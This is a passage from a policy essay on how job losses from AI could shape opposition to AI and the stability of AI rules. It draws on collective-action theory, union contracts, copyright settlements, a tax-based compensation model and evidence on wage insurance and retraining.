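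Fear about jobs may still have contributed. Cameron reports that it feeds the wider opposition to AI, and people worried about losing their jobs had few other chances to vote on the subject. The data centre could then be a substitute target, much as immigrants were for some people who lost out to robots. The total of 40 out of 41 fits whether or not fear about jobs mattered, but researchers could test this by comparing votes between neighbourhoods. If electricity was the main cause, opposition should depend on how much bills rose and how far away the site is. If fear about jobs mattered too, then among neighbourhoods with similar bills, opposition should also be stronger where more people work in exposed occupations.

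### Fear and actual loss

Many more people fear losing work to AI than have lost it. In an October 2026 report from TIAA, an American pension company, 40% of those surveyed considered AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans, as did 51% of the youngest workers. The question covers more than dismissal, but its wording can't explain a gap as large as that between 40% of people and one worker in 1,300.

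*Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* suggests that low-skilled workers might worry more about industrial robots because machines can take over routine tasks more easily, or that high-skilled workers might worry more because they read more about automation. AI gives high-skilled workers more reason to worry than robots did, and AI companies encourage that worry. According to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, Anthropic's filing to sell shares implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a sum based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn. An accountant could infer from this that their job might be at risk, without seeing an exposure score.

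People who still have their jobs are often better placed to act than people who have lost them, because they have colleagues, an income and perhaps a union. The Europeans most exposed to robots, by contrast, had less faith that they could influence politics. The Swing rioters had already lost work in earlier winters, but they began rioting in August, before that year's main threshing season, so some were probably trying to prevent further losses as well as protesting past ones.

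Fear of job loss, however, has a less durable effect on politics than job loss itself. A worker who has expected dismissal for five years and still has the job may stop voting on that fear, while a lost career can affect someone's politics for decades. Opposition based on fear could therefore be broad in 2026 and fade if AI creates enough new work, or harden if the losses occur.

Economists at Goldman Sachs expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027. They also point out that routine jobs have disappeared mostly during recessions and have not come back. If AI follows that pattern, many people could lose their work within a few months, which would make them easier to organise than today's scattered freelancers. But they could also blame the recession instead of AI.

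## Compensation and the stability of AI rules

If workers who lose out to AI turn against it, the laws politicians pass to satisfy them will become part of AI governance, which consists of the laws, official rules and voluntary commitments that constrain how people build and use AI. AI governance is stable if its rules survive changes of government, economic shocks and pressure from industry, and keep serving their stated purpose.

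A rule can change and still be stable if it keeps serving its purpose. Suppose a state makes doctors check every diagnosis from an AI system, in order to protect patients. If the systems become more accurate than doctors at reading one kind of scan, the state can exempt that scan and the rule will still protect patients. If doctors get the state to keep the check for that scan, the check will mainly protect their work. That would be a failure of stability, though a less obvious one than repealing the whole rule after an election while the systems still make dangerous mistakes.

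### How job losses could affect AI rules

A wave of layoffs could lead a legislature to ban many uses of AI within weeks. Laws written that quickly often ban harmless uses too, and people who want those uses back will press for repeal. If only one party supports the restrictions, they may end when that party loses power. Losses from Chinese imports pushed some American voters to the right and others to the left, so losses from AI might not produce a majority for any one set of rules.

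Job protection can also crowd out safety legislation. Legislators have limited time, and a bill to save call-centre jobs will interest more voters than one on testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies that want weaker rules can also describe all AI rules as job protection in disguise, which is more convincing when some of them are.

But job losses could also make AI rules last longer. Safety rules mostly guard against events that have not happened yet, so few voters notice when lobbyists weaken them. People whose income depends on a rule have a reason to follow every amendment for years. Some of the rules they want are also useful for safety. For example, if companies must disclose where they use AI, both a displaced illustrator and a safety inspector can use the information.

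Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report on AI and jobs, recommends policies that can outlast the governments that pass them, and gives Social Security and Medicare as examples. Both programmes have millions of beneficiaries who would punish a politician for cutting benefits, but few AI rules have supporters of that kind.

### Why small groups organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups defend their interests better than others. A rule that helps an occupation helps all its members, including those who did nothing to win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. If $n$ people share a benefit $V$ equally and a campaign for it costs $C$, any one of them will pay for the whole campaign only if

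$$\frac{V}{n} > C.$$

Suppose a rule on machine translation would be worth $5,000 a year to each of the 73,900 interpreters and translators in the United States, and a campaign for it would cost $2 million. Together they would gain about $370 million a year, and $27 from each would cover the campaign. But no translator would spend $2 million to gain $5,000, and anyone who keeps the $27 still benefits if the others pay. If the rule cost six AI companies the same $370 million, or about $62 million each, any one of them could profitably pay for the opposing campaign alone.

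Translators would still be easier to organise than their customers, who might each lose only a few dollars a year from the rule. A concentrated loss therefore gives workers an advantage in organising over the general public, but not over a handful of large companies.

Olson argued that large groups can overcome the problem by offering benefits that only members receive. The old musicians' and printers' unions could offer access to the best jobs. Freelancers have much less to offer one another. American labour law gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively, and they may break price-fixing laws if they agree on minimum fees. Among private-sector employees, just under 6% belong to a union, and Brookings found that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

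Olson's theory underestimates people who act out of anger or conviction. The labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 risked execution for a benefit their neighbours would share. The law can also solve the problem for a scattered group. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the lawyers take a share of any settlement, so most members need not do or pay anything.

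Olson added in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that small groups bear little of the cost they impose on everyone else. Translators hold about 0.05% of American jobs, so they would hardly notice if a rule that protected them made the whole country slightly poorer. A federation that represents much of the workforce has more reason to care about that loss.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called a national summit on AI at work for March 2026. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* describes an earlier regional summit in Cleveland, where it was evident that surveillance, automated scheduling and a loss of autonomy were already making many people's jobs worse. Workers with these complaints could support oversight of AI for years even if few of them ever lose their jobs to it.

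### Contracts and copyright

Some of the firmest limits on AI at work are in union contracts. Hollywood screenwriters struck in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. In July 2025, after a strike of more than ten months, video-game performers approved a contract that requires employers to get a performer's consent before using a digital replica of their voice or likeness. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike.

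A change of government does not cancel these contracts, but they last only a few years, and the unions have to win the terms again each time. They also cover only the companies that sign. The members could still stop production at that point because AI had not yet taken most of their work.

Copyright claims have led to larger payments. In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors and publishers whose books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The case was a class action, so most authors did not have to organise.

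The payment compensated copyright owners for piracy, not for lost work. A novelist with plenty of work could receive it, while an illustrator who had lost half their commissions but owned no rights in the listed books got nothing. The same judge had ruled in June that training AI on legally bought books was fair use, which needs no permission or payment. Under that ruling, a company could avoid a similar settlement by buying the books, and the authors would get little more than the price of a copy.

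Creative workers also helped to protect state AI laws that had little to do with them. In 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill, and technology companies lobbied for it. Senator Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, which had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices the year before. She withdrew from a compromise on the ban, saying it could leave children, creators and conservatives open to exploitation, and the Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Child-safety groups and many state officials had also opposed it. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

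### Laws on AI and employment

In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and Brookings reports similar bills in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. Such laws can protect students and patients as well as jobs. One way to tell which purpose matters more is to ask whether the law would allow an AI system that proved as safe and effective as a professional. A rule that sets a standard of care would allow it, while one that requires a human would not.

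California's 2024 law on health insurance decisions requires human judgement when companies use algorithms to decide what care to cover, and states with very different politics have copied the approach. This broad support should help these laws survive elections. The laws also preserve some reviewers' jobs, but they mainly benefit patients, who far outnumber reviewers.

Other proposals deal with employment directly. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make employers disclose layoffs caused by AI. New York legislators have introduced bills to tax, or deny subsidies to, companies that replace workers. New Jersey has several bills on a right to retraining. In its July 2025 AI plan, the federal government promised to keep evaluating AI's effect on the labour market and to offer rapid retraining, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action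 Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

AI safety rules can become law even when employment rules fail. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

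### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it refers vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

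The accord was a response to a series of AI safety failures, and Basu mentions no terms on jobs. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An agreement like this is easy to reach, and easy to abandon, because it doesn't require a vote in Congress. Workers had no part in it and, as far as the reported terms go, gain nothing from it directly, so they have little reason to defend it if a later president loses interest.

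None of these cases shows that job losses from AI have made rules more or less stable. Performers struck mainly over work they feared losing, the authors' settlement concerned piracy, and the accord followed security failures. To test for a causal link, researchers would need to compare how long rules last in states with similar politics and unions but different levels of job loss from AI, and most of the laws are too new for that.

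### Three kinds of worker

If job losses threaten AI rules, governments could try to compensate the losers before they organise. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the economists Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik work out who would have to pay. Their model has three kinds of worker. AI can replace substitutable workers, such as translators and routine programmers. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. The third group, which includes nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

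An employer can use AI in place of a substitutable worker, so it will pay that worker no more than the AI costs. As AI becomes cheaper, these workers' wages fall, even for those who keep their jobs. Complementary workers' wages rise faster than the economy because AI companies and other employers compete for them. The third group's wages rise in line with total output.

The next table uses values from one of Jackson and Kanik's illustrations, which leaves out the third group and assumes that only complementary workers build AI. There is one worker of each kind, and I scaled their wages to start at 100. If $A$ is AI's productivity relative to the level at which firms first find it worth using, the substitutable worker earns $100/\sqrt{A}$ and the complementary worker earns $100\sqrt{A}$.

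| AI productivity $A$ | Total income | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Tax that restores the loser to 100 | Tax that shares the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 212 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 250 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 333 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 425 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

When AI's productivity has doubled, total income is up by 12, but the substitutable worker has lost 29. A forecast would show 6% growth, although that worker's loss is more than twice the net gain.

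In the table, the government taxes the complementary worker's wage and gives the money to the substitutable worker. At $A = 4$, a tax of 25% raises 50, which brings the substitutable worker back to 100 and leaves the complementary worker with 150, so both are at least as well off as before. The rate needed to make up the substitutable worker's loss rises at first and then falls, because the complementary wage eventually grows much faster than the loss. If the aim is to give both workers the same percentage gain, the rate has to keep rising.

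Many people would prefer to tax AI companies' profits. In the model, competition removes these profits, so Jackson and Kanik also examine a single company that controls AI. It keeps its price high and sells less, which slows the fall in the substitutable wage. Its profit is the amount of AI it sells times its margin on each unit. Both start near zero and grow roughly in proportion to the improvement in AI, so the profit grows roughly with the square of that improvement. The workers' loss is proportional to the improvement, so it is much larger than the profit at first.

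With the same illustrative values, when AI is 10% more productive than at the start, the substitutable worker has lost about 2.4 and the company's profit is about 0.11. A tax that took nearly all of that profit would replace about 5% of the worker's loss. The profit could cover the whole loss only when $A$ reaches about 5.9. Until then, to compensate the worker fully, the government would also have to tax complementary workers or the owners of other scarce inputs to AI, such as computing equipment, energy and land.

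Retraining does not narrow the wage gap in this model. If more people learn to build AI, wages for work that complements AI fall, but AI also becomes cheaper to make, so wages for work it can replace fall in the same proportion. People who retrain still gain because they move to the higher wage.

Full compensation is possible under the model's favourable assumptions that workers are never unemployed and that taxes don't discourage work. A real tax would raise less than the table suggests. The government would also have to identify the losers, and it would be taxing a small group with large stakes, the kind Olson expected to lobby most effectively.

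### What wage insurance achieved

The United States has decades of experience in compensating workers who lose their jobs because of international trade. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for them in 1962, and the programme came to offer training and longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could instead choose wage insurance, which did not require training. If their new job paid less, the programme covered up to half the difference for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 could get $5,000 a year.

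Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, linked TAA petitions to employment records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. The two groups should be nearly identical except that only the older one could get wage insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which might draw some people out of work and hide part of wage insurance's effect. The researchers therefore measured the same difference among workers whose petitions the government had denied, and subtracted it.

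Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from finding work about three months sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry or move house, and there was no sign that they had settled for worse jobs.

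The programme more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Hyman and colleagues warn that this might not hold if a much larger share of displaced workers were eligible, since they might then compete for the same vacancies. The results are for people aged about 50, and younger workers could respond differently.

Wage insurance gets people back to work quickly but replaces little of a long-term loss. Long-serving workers in the Pennsylvania study of mass layoffs earned 25% less per year in the long term. For someone who had earned $40,000, that adds up to $200,000 over 20 years before discounting. Wage insurance would pay $10,000 of it.

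Similar schemes abroad did less well. Canada paid 75% of the wage gap in a randomised trial, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and many could not. Germany paid 50% in the first year and 30% in the second, but workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few took part. These conditions may explain the weak results better than any flaw in wage insurance itself.

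### What retraining achieved

Estimates of the effect of TAA training depend heavily on whom participants are compared with. A 2012 evaluation for the US government compared participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefits and found that participants were earning less four years later. But people who choose long training may have worse prospects to begin with. In a 2018 paper, Hyman relied on the variation in how often government investigators approved petitions. Workers who got help because they had a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the annual gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

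*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak et al., 2021) uses records from Virginia to compare TAA training with wage insurance, and concludes that the two may have similar long-term effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance does not require months in a classroom, an advantage that matters most to people near the end of their careers.

Randomised trials of other training programmes have had mixed results. A large American trial in the 1990s found modest gains for adults and none for young people. Programmes that train people for jobs with particular employers or industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of these programmes in 2020 and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34%. The programmes screened their applicants and served low-wage workers, so a 55-year-old translator should not expect the same gain.

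### Who would qualify

Anthropic (2026) published policies for three levels of disruption, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. At about 5% unemployment, it favours wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts that would eventually cover every working-age adult. At about 10%, it would add longer unemployment benefits and payments for basic needs. If unemployment rose above all historical peaks, governments might need new taxes and a universal income. The company also says it would support rules to slow displacement in a severe downturn, provided they applied to every firm.

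*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) proposes federal wage insurance for older workers, a national minimum for unemployment benefits, and higher taxes on investment income that would raise about $40 billion a year. PERI's *Solidarity Insurance* would extend unemployment insurance to groups including independent contractors and new entrants. The economist Liya Palagashvili, quoted in The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, wants states to develop similar benefits for contractors who can't find work.

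| Proposal | Who qualifies | What triggers payment | Are freelancers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance (Anthropic) | Displaced workers | A lower-paid new job | Not specified |
| Basic needs payments (Anthropic) | People who have used up unemployment benefits, and new entrants without work | National unemployment of about 10% | Only in the most severe scenario, which adds people who never qualified for unemployment benefits |
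| Investment accounts (Anthropic) | Eventually all working-age adults, with exposed groups first | None; they start before job losses | Eventually |
| Wage insurance (Horwitz and Moller) | Workers above an unspecified age | A lower-paid new job because of AI | Not specified |
| Wider unemployment insurance (PERI) | Employees, contractors and new entrants | Loss of work, with more support in downturns | Yes |
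| Contractor benefits (Palagashvili) | Independent contractors | Inability to find work | Yes |

National triggers, like aggregate forecasts, can miss losses concentrated in one occupation. If every interpreter and translator in the United States lost all their work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points. Anthropic recommends watching wages and underemployment too, but the national figures for these would hardly move either.

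Even the proposals that cover freelancers mostly pay people who have run out of work. To help those who still work but earn less, a scheme would have to insure income. It could compare each freelancer's reported income with their average for the previous three years and pay part of any large fall, but only if typical income in the occupation had also fallen. That condition would exclude most people who had merely had a bad year. It would also require income statistics by occupation that include the self-employed.

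If a scheme covers only losses caused by AI, each claim requires proof that AI was the cause. This was already difficult under TAA, and employers sometimes blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* instead recommends ordinary unemployment insurance, which exists in all 50 states and responds to many kinds of shock. These are good reasons to improve it first, though it would still miss most of the freelancers who have lost income so far. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) argues that the underlying problem is excessive employer power rather than AI, and recommends stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment.

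### Does compensation reduce opposition?

The wage insurance study measured jobs and earnings, so it can't show whether the payments changed anyone's politics. *Costly Jobs* (2011), by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, offers more direct evidence. It found that President Bush's share of the vote fell more between 2000 and 2004 in areas that had lost more jobs to foreign competition. The fall was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for TAA. This is encouraging, but the government did not approve workers at random, and a vote for the president is only an indirect sign of support for trade.

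Unions can withdraw their support for open trade when promised compensation does not arrive. The AFL-CIO supported President Kennedy's trade bill in 1962, partly because it included Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The conditions for receiving TAA were so strict that the government approved no petition until 1969. By the early 1970s the federation was calling the programme "burial insurance" and supporting a bill to restrict imports. Imports had also grown by then, so the unpaid benefits were not the only reason for the change.

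Compensation also needs political support to last. Congress let TAA's authority to approve new groups of workers expire in July 2022, and a programme for people displaced by AI could also lapse once the layoffs were no longer in the news. Social Security is safer because almost everyone expects to use it. Designers of compensation for AI therefore have to choose between payments to a small occupation, which are cheap and can be generous but which few voters will defend, and payments to everyone, which are popular but leave little for the people who lost most.

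Even generous payments may leave some people angry, since money does not replace pride in a skill.

### Warning people in advance

Governments usually set up compensation programmes after the losses have begun, and a forecast could help them start sooner. The Carnegie Endowment recommends designing and testing wage insurance now because the outlook is so uncertain. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests exploring an adjustment assistance programme that could expand as AI's effects on jobs grow. Neither approach requires an accurate prediction of which occupations will shrink.

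A government could also base payments on a conditional forecast. It might announce that if typical earnings in an occupation fall by 20% within two years, people already working in it will receive income support. It would have to measure the fall correctly but not predict it. The forecast would help it estimate the cost and decide which occupations to watch most closely.

Publishing a forecast can do harm if people act on it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, yet years later American hospitals were still short of radiologists. If students had followed his advice, the shortage would have been worse. Clients who read a bleak forecast for translators could also stop looking for good ones, which would help bring about the predicted decline.

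A forecast could also provoke resistance. Freelancers often can't tell whether others have lost work too. An official estimate would show them that they share a problem, which would make them easier to organise and give AI companies a reason to dispute the numbers.

The best experimental evidence suggests that telling workers about automation does little to change their policy views. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on jobs. This convinced them that machines threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and a warning about a person's own occupation might have a stronger effect.

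A warning may have a different effect when it comes with an offer of compensation. New York's newspaper printers accepted computers in return for job guarantees, but they had a strong union, so their case is weak evidence about scattered freelancers. Researchers could test the idea by giving some translators a forecast of their future earnings and others the same forecast with a guaranteed payment if it came true. They could then ask both groups which restrictions on AI they would support, and later check who had joined a campaign.
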